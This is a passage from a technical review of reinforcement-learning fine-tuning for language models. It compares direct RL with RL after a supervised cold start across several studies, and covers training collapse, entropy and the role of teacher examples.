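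On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed under both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. The collapse came later under PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO. The WebShop runs did not collapse, perhaps because they used a larger model that was already fairly good at the task.

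Early in the Bandit runs, the model gave varied reasons for its choices, but later it repeated a few fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap" because the model trains on its own output and keeps reinforcing whatever wording happened to earn a reward.

The clearest warning of collapse was a fall in the spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem. On Frozen Lake under PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, but average reward didn't fall until step 90. The model was unlikely to recover after a large spike in the gradient, which sets the size of each update. These spikes came at about step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake.

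A narrow spread of rewards can make GRPO's updates erratic, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 15 of 16 rollouts earn 1 and the other earns 0.9 because of a small formatting slip, that last rollout's advantage is about −3.87, the same as if it had earned 0. As real differences between rollouts disappear, a trivial slip can therefore count as much as a complete failure. This can't be the whole explanation, since PPO's gradients spiked too, and PPO doesn't normalize rewards within a group this way.

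In the Echo Trap, the model produces too few distinct responses, so RL has little to compare, whereas in an entropy explosion it produces too many, most of them useless. An entropy bonus, a small reward for varied output, might help with the first problem but would worsen the second. Wang and colleagues' runs already included a small bonus, but some still collapsed.

The two problems can also occur in the same study. Wang and colleagues describe the Echo Trap in terms of falling entropy, but they report that entropy rose rapidly or became erratic when GRPO collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban. They regard a steady decline as healthy. Someone monitoring only for low entropy would have missed those failures.

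Even steady entropy can hide a problem. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning looks varied but no longer depends on the problem. They use a standard identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the problem and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all problems, H(Z | X) is the variety among attempts at one problem, and I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which problem the model was solving.

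Suppose there are two equally common problems and a model has two stock openings. If it picks an opening at random, the entropy of the opening given the problem, H(Z | X), is 0.69 nats, and the mutual information between problem and opening, I(X; Z), is 0. If it always picks the opening that suits the problem, H(Z | X) is 0 and I(X; Z) is 0.69 nats. The entropy that researchers usually monitor corresponds to H(Z | X), so the random model would look healthier.

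To detect template collapse, *RAGEN-2* checks which problem in the batch makes each piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 problems, this check would pick the right one only 1.56% of the time if the reasoning ignored the problem. A measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Because +0.39 is still modest, the measure is better for warning of collapse than for predicting final performance.

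*RAGEN-2* also traces template collapse to a narrow spread of rewards. When the researchers sorted problems by that spread, they found that the reward contributed more to the update on problems with a wider spread, while the contribution from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed the same. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominate on problems with little spread. Because they act in the same way on every problem, they can make the model's responses to different problems more alike.

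### When the model ignores the procedure

*Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* used a much larger model than the ones that collapsed. The ranking model started from RedOne, which Xiaohongshu had built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained further on the company's own data. Under direct RL, it often failed to follow its prescribed steps.

The steps included applying the company's rules for special cases and ended with a verdict. The reward depended only on the verdict. A model that skipped the rules and guessed correctly received the same reward as one that followed them, so ordinary RL gave it no incentive to follow the steps.

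The only evidence that direct RL failed here is one sentence about preliminary experiments, with no failure rate and no score for direct RL. The comparison of later stages is more informative. After a cold start on 150,000 worked examples, the model had 59.4% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for a model trained to give only the label. RL then raised the cold-started model to 80.9%. The model seems to have learned the procedure from the examples but gained most of its accuracy through RL.

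The engineers then changed how RL assigned credit. A program compared each step's score with the correct label. If the final verdict was right, training reinforced only the steps whose scores were also right. If the verdict was wrong, training penalized only the steps whose scores were wrong. This raised accuracy slightly, to 81.2%. The method needs a model that already writes the steps in the expected form, so it almost requires a cold start.

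*ACLArena* also treated format as something to teach before RL. Qwen3-8B-Base learned mathematics and instruction following by RL alone, and its accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 6.5% to 25.8%. For web search and online retail, where the model had to manage up to 15 tools, the researchers added a cold start because the base model had not learned the format for calling tools. This precaution is sensible for a base model, but an instruction-tuned model has often learned such a format already, as Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had before RL corrupted it.

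### Which causes have researchers tested?

The best-tested cause is training on problems whose rewards barely vary. *RAGEN* ranked problems at each step by the spread of their rewards and discarded those with the least. On Frozen Lake under PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The filtering helped less under GRPO. It used no demonstrations, so a cold start is not the only way to prevent a collapse. *RAGEN* did not compare its runs with cold-started ones, so it can't show that skipping the cold start caused the collapse.

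The design of the reward can also cause a collapse, even after a cold start. *InftyThink+* used models that had already had a cold start to test three versions of a reward that favours correct answers in fewer rounds. With a limit of five rounds, a correct answer that took three earned 0.84 under the mildest version, 0.60 under the middle one and 0.51 under the harshest. Accuracy held up under the mildest version, collapsed near the end of training under the middle one, and declined on both AIME sets under the harshest. The paper suggests that the stronger penalties trained the model to stop before it had reasoned enough.

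Mismatched prompts are another likely cause. Qwen3-1.7B scored 20% on BFCL-V3 after SFT, then fell to 0 after RL. Hao and colleagues attribute the drop to the empty thinking block that switches off Qwen3's reasoning mode, which was in the RL prompts but not in the SFT examples, and they support this by comparing rewards with and without the block. They also deleted the block before each RL update, so the model generated answers from one prompt and was trained on them under another. This mismatch may have harmed the direct run too, since the method that deleted hints before updating had the same mismatch and also failed.

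The alternating methods did much better on this model, scoring 23.25 with failed questions alone and 19.50 with critiques added. But their RL rounds totaled 200 steps instead of 300, so the model had less time to collapse.

The experiments show that a cold start can prevent a collapse, but they do not show how, because SFT before RL changes the output format, the starting success rate and the entropy all at once. A cold start on correctly formatted but unhelpful tool calls would show whether format alone is enough, but none of these studies tried one. The accounts of runaway control tokens and self-reinforcing phrases plausibly describe what happened, but their explanations of why it happened are inferences.

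These results are also weak evidence about larger models. The instruction-tuned models whose collapses researchers tracked step by step had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Hao and colleagues report one set of scores per method, with no repeated runs. All of the tracked collapses involved tools, small games or very long reasoning. Larger models have trained with direct RL on similar tasks without collapsing. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did not collapse on WebShop, and Petrenko and colleagues obtained strong results with Qwen3-32B on AppWorld's long tool-using tasks, although that model had already learned to reason.

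## Does skipping the cold start lower final performance?

A direct RL run can avoid collapse and still score lower than it would have with a cold start. To measure that loss, researchers need to train the same model on the same task with the same RL recipe, once with a cold start and once without. Several well-known successes of direct RL have no matching cold-start run, so they don't show whether a cold start would have led to a higher final score.

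The paired comparisons had mixed results. Skipping the cold start made almost no difference on optimization problems and short searches. It improved performance on questions about videos but lowered it by 32 percentage points on a long diagnostic task.

### Where both routes reach about the same score

*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to turn planning problems written in plain language into mathematics that a solver can handle. A typical problem lists a factory's costs, machine hours and contracts, and the model must find the production plan with the highest profit. The model has up to eight turns to write Python code, run it, read the output and revise. It earns 1 point if its code produces the correct profit (or whatever other value the problem requires), plus up to 0.3 for format.

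The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. With the same tools but no further training, it averaged 36.3% over eight benchmarks, so RL had plenty of successful attempts to reinforce. For the cold start, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on complete written solutions, without tool calls or corrections. These examples could teach it how to formulate a problem and write the code, but not when to test a draft or how to respond to an error.

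Direct RL reached an average of 70.4%, compared with 69.6% for SFT followed by RL. SFT alone raised the average to 64.6%. Over all problems pooled together, direct RL scored 80.38% and SFT followed by RL scored 80.32%.

On individual benchmarks, the two models look very different. MAMO-C consists of complex linear-programming problems, and there the cold-started model led by almost 13 points. On OptMATH, direct RL led by almost 7. It would be tempting to conclude that the two routes teach different skills, but Lu and colleagues also trained a separate main model by direct RL from the same starting point:

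| Run | Average of eight benchmarks | MAMO-C | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | 69.6 | 76.6 | 23.5 |
| Direct RL, comparison run | 70.4 | 64.0 | 30.1 |
| Direct RL, main model | 69.7 | 76.1 | 16.9 |

The two directly trained models differ by 12 points on MAMO-C and 13 on OptMATH. When Lu and colleagues tested the main model three times, its MAMO-C score had a standard deviation of about 3 points, so random variation in testing doesn't easily explain the difference. Training runs evidently vary a lot on single benchmarks, so a 13-point gap between one run with a cold start and one without is weak evidence about the cold start's effect.

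The two averages are best treated as tied, because their order depends on ComplexOR, another of the eight benchmarks. Scores on ComplexOR move in steps of 5.56 points, which implies that it has only 18 problems. The direct RL model solved two more of them than the cold-started model did. Without ComplexOR, the cold-started model would lead by 74.0% to 73.3%.

The same recipe failed on Qwen3-8B-Base. The model had trouble following the output format, and its reward began to fall after about 60 steps. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model needs SFT first but an instruction-tuned model does not. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. However, the larger model was the one that failed, so lack of capacity is an unlikely explanation.

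*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports a similar tie on a different task. Its system, FactAgent, answers factual questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. At each turn, the model can search, save facts from the latest results, or answer, and it must write its choice in JSON, a strict data format. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave exactly the right answer to 34.9% of the test questions.

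For the cold start, the researchers let this model attempt questions, kept 600 correct and well-formed attempts, and fine-tuned it on them. Its score fell slightly, to 32.3%. RL then raised it to 49.5%, compared with 51.2% for direct RL. The tests contain more than 51,000 questions, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the 1.7-point gap, but variation between training runs might.

Direct RL occasionally collapsed into garbled JSON that the system couldn't execute, which never happened after the cold start. Direct RL's 51.2% therefore comes from a run that didn't collapse. If a collapsed run scored zero and couldn't be repeated, direct RL would have the lower expected score once more than about 3% of runs collapsed. In practice, a team can restart, so a collapse wastes computing time, and a full run took about 32 hours on eight A100 GPUs. FactAgent's RL learning rate was ten times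 PEARL's, which may have made collapses more likely.

On this task, the reward affected performance far more than the cold start did. FactAgent gave the model an extra reward for finding facts that tended to appear in successful attempts at the same question. Without that reward, direct RL reached only 40.5%, almost 11 points lower.

### Where the demonstrations do harm

In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-video model from Alibaba, to answer questions about videos. They call Qwen2.5-VL a base model, but it already answered questions directly, in about ten tokens, before further training. For the cold start they used Video-R1-CoT, an existing collection of worked reasoning about videos.

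| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT only | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
| Direct RL | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

SFT lowered the model's scores on all three tests, and RL recovered little of the loss. On VideoMME, it recovered 1.6 of the 5.9 points lost. After RL, the cold-started model still scored lower on every test than it had before SFT.

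Liu and colleagues attribute the bad result to low-quality reasoning in the examples. That is plausible, but their evidence that the reasoning was poor is mostly the bad result itself. Fine-tuning the same model on better solutions to the same questions would test this explanation directly.

The type of question may also have contributed to the drop. Liu and colleagues retested three earlier video models that had learned to reason through RL. On VideoMME, all three scored slightly higher when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning helped all three on VideoMMMU, which includes problems from filmed physics lessons. Many video questions depend on perceiving the scene correctly, and a long written analysis adds chances to misdescribe it. This can't explain the whole drop, though, because the direct-RL model in the table also reasoned before answering and its score didn't fall.

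### Where skipping it costs a great deal

In *TRACE*, Sun, Shi and He (2026) built a simulator of online advertising. In each episode, either a campaign's results have changed for one of 11 hidden reasons, such as a higher bid or an ad that viewers have grown tired of, or there is no real change. The model searches several tables of daily figures with Python and SQL, a database language. It must name the cause and, for some causes, the exact group affected, such as mobile users in the United States. A program can check the answer because the simulator chose the cause.

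Sun and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. They call it "base" without saying whether it is instruction-tuned. It probably is, since its name lacks Qwen3's "-Base" suffix and it could already hold a conversation that included around 22 tool calls.

One RL run started from the model as released, and the other started from the same model after SFT on 1,200 investigations by Claude Opus 4.8, all of which had reached the right answer. Both runs used the same reward and lasted 300 steps.

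| Training | Fully correct, one attempt | Fully correct at least once in five | Answers the program could read | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | 37.0% | 53% | 22.1 |
| Direct RL | 43.4% | 71.1% | 68% | 16.0 |
| SFT only | 63.7% | 76.2% | 100% | 10.8 |
| SFT, then RL | 75.7% | 85.1% | 100% | 11.7 |

Direct RL nearly tripled the starting score but still scored lower than SFT alone. The resulting model was also less efficient, making about five more tool calls per episode than the SFT model.

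Much of the gap comes from the format of the final answer. After direct RL, the program could extract a decision from only 68% of the answers. Among the answers it could read, about 64% were fully correct, which narrows the gap with the cold-started model from 32 points to 12. This adjustment is rough because the unreadable answers may have come from harder episodes.

The size of the gap also depends on how strictly the parser enforces the output format. The figures in the table come from a parser that accepts missing explanations and similar slips. Under a stricter parser that requires the complete prescribed structure, direct RL scores 31.7%, even though the model's diagnoses are the same. The cold-started model still scores 75.7%, so the gap widens to 44 points.

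It is odd that RL didn't fix this, since an unreadable answer earned no reward. But the format alone was worth only 5% of the reward, and a longer run or a larger format reward might have closed part of the gap.

RL did not always help after a cold start either. When Sun and colleagues removed the reward for a completely correct answer and kept only the graded credit, RL lowered the SFT model's score from 63.7% to 59.6%. RL also made the model name a cause too often. On the 20 test episodes in which nothing had really changed, accuracy fell from 41% to 28% under direct RL, and from 76% to 49% when RL followed SFT.

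### What the single successful runs add

The largest direct-RL success from an instruction-tuned model comes from the French company Mistral. In *Magistral*, Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral Medium 3 Instruct on mathematics and programming by RL alone. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6% in the resulting model, Magistral Medium. They describe this as a gain of nearly 50%, meaning percentage points.

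The model kept its other skills. Its score on Mistral's version of IF-Eval rose from 86.8% to 87.4%, whereas R1-Zero's score on a similar test had fallen.

The run needed a good deal of care, so its success doesn't mean that a simpler recipe would have worked. Rastogi and colleagues cut about 700,000 mathematics problems down to 38,000 that were neither too easy nor too hard. During training, they discarded groups of attempts that all had the same outcome, moved to harder problems as the model improved, and twice raised the length at which responses began to lose reward.

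Magistral Medium has no comparison run that differs only in having a cold start, but one experiment comes close. Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million responses from public datasets of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, then applied RL with their hardest problems. They report that the resulting model matched R1 on mathematics and code. R1 scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 and 65.9% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, compared with 64.9% and 59.4% for Magistral Medium. A cold start from a strong outside teacher therefore probably added five or six points, although the RL data also differed.

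Mistral ran a fuller comparison on the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3, using solutions written by Magistral Medium for the cold start. On AIME 2025, SFT alone reached 55.6%, direct RL 51.9%, and SFT followed by RL 62.8%. The ranking was the same on LiveCodeBench, at 52.2%, 46.4% and 55.8% respectively. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, direct RL scored 68.8%, SFT followed by RL 68.2%, and SFT alone 63.4%.

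In Rastogi and colleagues' experiments, RL without a cold start scored 9 to 11 points lower on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench than RL with one. On AIME 2024, direct RL roughly matched SFT on a larger model's solutions, a result they stress as contrary to DeepSeek's experience with small models.

*L0* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2025) also reports large gains from direct RL, but it has no comparison run with a cold start, so we can't tell what one would have added. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a system that searches the web by writing and running Python code. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, exact matches rose from 22% to 41%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they rose from 22% to 62%. The headline SimpleQA gain, from 30% to 80%, is based on another language model's judgments of the answers.

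In *L0*, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which Alibaba had already trained to reason, began with fewer exact matches than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 14.8% against 20.9% across four test sets. After RL they scored about the same, at 44.7% and 44.1%, although the Qwen3 model is little more than half the size. Earlier reasoning training may therefore help a model gain more from RL, even if its starting score is lower. However, the two models come from different generations, so other improvements could explain the larger gain.

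Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) state in *Logic-RL* that a cold start is "a bonus, not a necessity", but the cold start they tested was ordinary instruction tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The two models improved along nearly identical curves, and the instruction-tuned model finished slightly ahead. The experiment did not compare runs with and without supervised fine-tuning on reasoning.

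Their main run is still good evidence that direct RL can work. It started from a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%, and accuracy on eight-character puzzles, which were absent from training, rose from 1% to 67%. Xie and colleagues also report gains of 125% on AIME and 38% on AMC, another mathematics competition. These gains are relative, unlike Mistral's 50%.

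The base model used by Xie and colleagues trained smoothly, while the one in *PEARL* collapsed. The required format may explain the difference. A knights-and-knaves answer needs two pairs of tags, and Xie and colleagues recommend putting the first tag in the prompt so that a base model has less to get right. The model in *PEARL* had to write working code, call a tool, read the result and complete a final program, all in the right places.

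### What separates the cases

The five paired comparisons are fairly consistent once the effect of SFT alone is considered. The table lists them from the largest benefit of a cold start to the largest harm.

| Task and starting model | Source of the SFT examples | Before training | SFT only | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising diagnosis, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9 | 63.7 | 43.4 | 75.7 |
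| AIME 2024, Mistral Small 3 | Magistral Medium | 32.2 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| Optimization problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Public datasets and curated solutions | 36.3 | 64.6 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Wikipedia search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | The model itself | 34.9 | 32.3 | 51.2 | 49.5 |
| VideoMME, Qwen2.5-VL | Existing video-reasoning dataset | 66.0 | 60.1 | 66.1 | 61.7 |

In both cases where SFT lowered the score, the cold-started model still scored below direct RL after its own RL training. Where SFT alone beat direct RL by a wide margin, the cold-started model stayed far ahead after RL. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that if SFT makes a model worse at the task, adding RL is unlikely to make it more accurate than direct RL would. A team can test for this drop right after SFT, before running RL.

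The clearest difference between the cold starts is the source of their examples. The two that raised final scores used solutions from a stronger model. FactAgent's examples came from the model itself, so it had little new to learn from them. Whether a cold start helps therefore depends partly on access to a good teacher model.

Whether a cold start helps or harms a model depends on how strong the model is relative to the examples, not just on whether it is weak or strong. Mistral Medium 3 was far from weak, yet solutions from DeepSeek-R1 appear to have helped it. Qwen2.5-VL got worse after training on examples that were apparently no better than what it could already produce.

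The length of the interaction matters too. The trained model made fewer than two tool calls per problem on six of PEARL's eight benchmarks, and FactAgent averaged about four steps. Direct RL fell far behind on the advertising task, which took between 10 and 22 tool calls, as it had in *InfoAgent*'s long web searches. Long written reasoning doesn't seem to cause the same problem, since Magistral's models learned to write many thousands of tokens by RL alone. The difficulty probably comes from having to make many tool decisions in a row and still finish with a usable answer.

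Demonstrations help less when the model is already familiar with the task. Of the optimization problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed before direct RL and solved afterwards, 74% had failed because the code didn't run. The model could learn to fix such errors from the error messages. It gets no comparable message when it misdiagnoses a problem whose cause is hidden in several tables of advertising data.

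The starting score is a weaker guide to final performance than the earlier experiments suggested. In those experiments, direct RL reached at least three-quarters of the cold-started score whenever the model began above about 10%. The model in *TRACE* began at 15.9% but reached only 57% of the cold-started score. Evidently, a model can succeed often enough for RL to begin and still not catch up with a cold-started model.

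A bug in the training software could distort any of these comparisons. If it weakened SFT, the results would look the same as those from training on bad examples. The score would drop after SFT, RL would start from a worse model, and skipping the cold start would seem wise. Researchers who report harm from SFT can guard against this by running the same code on examples already known to help. A very light SFT stage can mislead in a similar way. FactAgent's 600 examples, in batches of 64 over two passes, would give only about 19 updates if each attempt counted as one example.

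Other choices favour the cold start. *TRACE* gave both models 300 steps of RL, so the cold-started model received its demonstrations as extra training. A cold start also includes the cost of the teacher, which is close to zero for a team that can download good solutions. Mistral produced its own with Magistral Medium, which had learned to reason by direct RL, so a full account of Magistral Small's cold start would include the cost of training that model.

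## What does the supervised stage teach?

A cold start helped Mistral's small model with mathematics but made Qwen2.5-VL worse at answering questions about videos. Whether it helps depends partly on what the model learns from the examples. The model might learn a format, meaning where the reasoning goes, how to mark the answer and when to stop. It might also learn ways of reasoning, such as which steps to try and when to run code.

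If the supervised stage helps by teaching format, examples with wrong reasoning in the right layout should prepare a model for RL about as well as correct ones. If it helps by teaching ways of reasoning, examples with the same layout but different content should lead to different results.

### Eight wrong sums

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested the format account by deliberately damaging the examples. They used OLMo-2-1B, a base model, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. From about 600 wrong answers in a trial run, they identified six common types of mistake, such as a miscalculation or a forgotten step. A program then inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and recalculated the later lines. In one problem about a class of 18 students, the corrupted solution multiplies by two where it should divide,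 and ends with 72 students.

The researchers placed each type of mistake in either the first or the last equation. They also varied whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong, and corrupted between 10% and 100% of the examples. Including one uncorrupted set for comparison, there were 361 settings. They trained each model with SFT on its examples, then with GRPO on the original problems.

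The main results are pass@2 scores, which measure the chance that at least one of two sampled answers is correct. This gives higher scores than single-attempt accuracy. For example, a model with a 45% chance of answering each problem correctly in one attempt would score about 70%.

| Training | Pass@2 |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct solutions | 43.61 |
| SFT on fully corrupted solutions (average) | 13.80 |
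| GRPO only | 35.00 |
| Correct solutions, then GRPO | 60.71 |
| Fully corrupted solutions, then GRPO (average) | about 60 |
| Eight correct three-line examples, then GRPO | 60.93 |
| Eight wrong three-line examples, then GRPO | 69.30 |

RL repaired nearly all of the damage. Even the worst of the 360 corrupted settings ended only 1.83 points below the uncorrupted one. One model scored about 0.04% after SFT, which suggests that about one in 600 groups of eight attempts would have contained a success. But the GRPO run lasted 40,000 steps, so it would have included about 60 such groups even if the model never improved. RL can therefore work from a very low starting success rate if the run is long enough.

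The three-line examples had almost no reasoning to imitate. One consisted of the question 655 + 115, a statement that the sum was 26, and the answer 26. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns form from SFT and finds reasoning that works during RL.

The overall pattern is stronger evidence than the score of 69.30%. Eight correct sums led to a score more than 8 points lower than eight wrong ones. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training examples, so much of that difference may be variation between runs. But Misra and colleagues tried sets of 8 to 256 short examples, and nearly all of them led to higher scores than every one of the 361 sets of full solutions.

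That advantage may come as much from the small amount of SFT as from the simple content. Four passes in batches of four make 8 updates on eight examples and about 6,900 on the full set. A cold start on eight real GSM8K solutions would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one.

Answer format also affects the scores, because the scoring program accepts an answer only after a particular marker. On a single attempt, the model trained with GRPO alone trailed the short-example models by up to 39 points. With 32 attempts, it reached 80.1%, less than 10 points behind. It could produce a correct answer in the accepted format for most problems, but not reliably.

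An instruction-tuned model already has much of what those eight examples supplied, and the one tested in *PEARL* did about equally well with or without a cold start. The jump from 35% to 69% is therefore a poor guide to what such a model would gain. GSM8K solutions are also only a few lines long, so the experiment can't show whether wrong examples would be as harmless in tasks that take thousands of words or dozens of tool calls.

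### Examples of how to work with a tool

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *ASTER* that the content of the examples can matter a great deal. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 on competition mathematics and let it run Python code up to 50 times per problem. The experiment tests whether a model that can already reason needs examples of tool use. It doesn't test direct RL on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, because Alibaba had already trained this one to reason at length.

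They compared five starting conditions, all followed by GRPO:

| Starting condition | Cold-start examples | Tool use during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Direct RL | None | Stayed minimal |
| Direct RL, rewarding a correct answer only if the model used the tool | None | Rose at first, then often shrank to a brief check |
| ReTool | Written solutions with some calculations turned into code | Rose, then fell |
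| DemyAgent | Complete solutions by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | About 4 calls per problem |
| ASTER | 45,000 complete solutions by GPT-OSS-20B | Stayed high |

Most of the ReTool and DemyAgent examples contained only one or two tool calls, and fewer than 2% contained more than ten. Models trained on them did no better after RL than the model with no cold start. ASTER's examples included far more long exchanges with the tool, and the model trained on them was the most accurate. All runs used the same conversation template, so the template is unlikely to explain the difference.

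Without suitable examples, the model tended to reason at length and then run a little code to confirm its answer. Zhang and colleagues call this "interaction collapse", and it can happen without a fall in reward. Policy entropy was highest throughout RL in the ASTER run, and it fell quickly in the direct RL run and the run that started from the ReTool examples. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ASTER model kept exploring while the others settled early on a narrow routine.

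They then divided their own 45,000 examples by the number of tool calls. SFT on the 4,000 examples with at least nine calls led to the highest accuracy after RL, followed by the full set, the examples with at most five calls, and finally the 22,000 with at most one call. The smallest set also involved the least SFT, about 190 updates compared with about 1,000 for the one-call set, which may have helped keep entropy high. But the full set involved about 2,100 updates and still led to higher accuracy than the one-call set, so the amount of SFT can't fully explain the results.

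In ASTER, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 72.7% to 54.6% after SFT on the 4,000 examples, then rose to 85.0% after RL. In the paired comparisons of final scores, a model that got worse after SFT stayed behind direct RL. ASTER is an exception, perhaps because SFT replaced the model's familiar way of solving problems with an unfamiliar one that RL could improve further. A drop after SFT is therefore a warning sign, but not a reliable reason to abandon a cold start.

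Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to grade each model's planning, coding, handling of errors and use of tools. Every cold-started model scored higher than the direct-RL model, including the two that were no more accurate. The grading instructions penalized long reasoning by hand, so the grades partly measured how closely a model followed the preferred style.

The limit on tool calls during RL also affected what the model learned. The researchers trained two models from the same 4,000-example cold start, one with a limit of 10 tool calls per problem and the other with a limit of 50. When tests allowed 256 calls, the model trained with the higher limit scored 83.0% and the other scored 77.7%. But the higher-limit model relied on having the tool available, and when tests allowed only two calls, it scored 32.3%, compared with 51.5% for the other.

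### Why a stronger teacher can make RL less stable

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to answer questions that require several facts by first listing smaller questions, then searching for each one and summarizing the results. Direct RL failed in different ways on different models. After an earlier round of RL on summarizing, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began with an entropy of about 0.06, roughly equivalent to choosing one token 99% of the time, and stayed there. It wrote plans in the right format, but its reasoning didn't follow them. Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally for about 50 steps before its entropy rose past 2.5, equivalent to an even choice among about 12 tokens, and its reward collapsed.

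Only Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to plan through RL alone, and only after RL had taught it to summarize search results. Qian and colleagues used this small model to write 4,500 examples for other models. For comparison, they collected 4,500 correct examples from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and tested both sets on three base models.

The small model's examples led to average scores 1.0 to 1.6 points higher after RL than the larger model's did. More importantly, RL stayed stable after SFT on the small model's examples, but after SFT on the larger model's examples it collapsed in multiple runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. The scores for those runs therefore come from the best checkpoints before the collapse.

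Qian and colleagues argue that the larger model wrote in ways the smaller ones couldn't reliably reproduce. The SFT loss gives some reason to expect this difficulty. A token the model gives a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, while one at 0.1% adds 6.9, so examples full of unlikely tokens change the model's weights more. If the model learns only part of the new style, RL starts with a model that can't control its output well.

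This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The small model had already been trained with the same rewards for planning that the later RL stage used, so its examples probably suited those rewards better. Qian and colleagues also didn't report how probable each set of examples was under the models that learned from them. Measuring that before SFT would test their explanation more directly.

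They do report entropy after the cold start, which was between 0.12 and 0.28 in all eight runs they measured. They consider this range workable for RL. A cold start may therefore help an instruction-tuned model stuck near 0.06 by making its output more varied, and may help a base model with high entropy by making its output less varied. But the range describes successful cold starts on one task, and without the corresponding figures for the 72B model's examples, it can't show that entropy separates stable runs from unstable ones.

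A badly constructed cold start can also make RL unstable or even cause it to collapse, according to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a report by the GLM-V Team at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The team removed examples with mixed languages, redundant thoughts and inconsistent formatting before training its image-and-text models. It observed that RL still worked after a cold start on noisy reasoning, but cleaner examples led to steadier training and better results. The report gives no figures for either observation, so it's unclear how bad the examples must be before RL fails.

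The form of the examples may explain why these results differ from Misra and colleagues'. Their program changed the numbers and operations in a solution but kept its layout and most of its wording, so even completely wrong examples were consistent in form. The 72B model's examples reached correct answers but may have required smaller models to write in an unfamiliar way. The stability of RL may depend more on a consistent form that the model can reproduce than on whether every step is correct.

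### Correcting the model's own attempts

Even a perfect set of examples leaves out most of the mistakes a weaker model will make. For example, a weaker model controlling a household robot might try to open a drawer that isn't there. A skilled teacher would rarely make that mistake, so its recorded attempts would seldom show how to recover, and the weaker model might just repeat the command.

On-policy warm-up addresses this by having the teacher correct the student's own attempts. *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (Qiao, He and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B as students and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. The student first attempts a task. Training then raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's most likely next token at each position in that attempt, including positions that follow a mistake. After 40 steps, training switches to GRPO for 60 steps without the teacher.

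They tested the method on two text simulations, ALFWorld, which sets household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which sets simple scientific ones. The results for Qwen3-4B on new tasks were:

| Training, 100 steps in total | ALFWorld, success rate | ScienceWorld, score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's corrections only | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Direct GRPO | 86.6 | 61.2 |
| SFT on all of the teacher's attempts, then GRPO | 80.3 | 61.9 |
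| SFT on the teacher's successful attempts, then GRPO | 87.8 | 63.6 |
| On-policy warm-up, then GRPO | 96.7 | 68.2 |

The teacher succeeded on only about 46% of the ALFWorld attempts that Qiao and colleagues collected for SFT. A cold start can therefore help a model reach a success rate far above its teacher's, if the model is then trained with RL.

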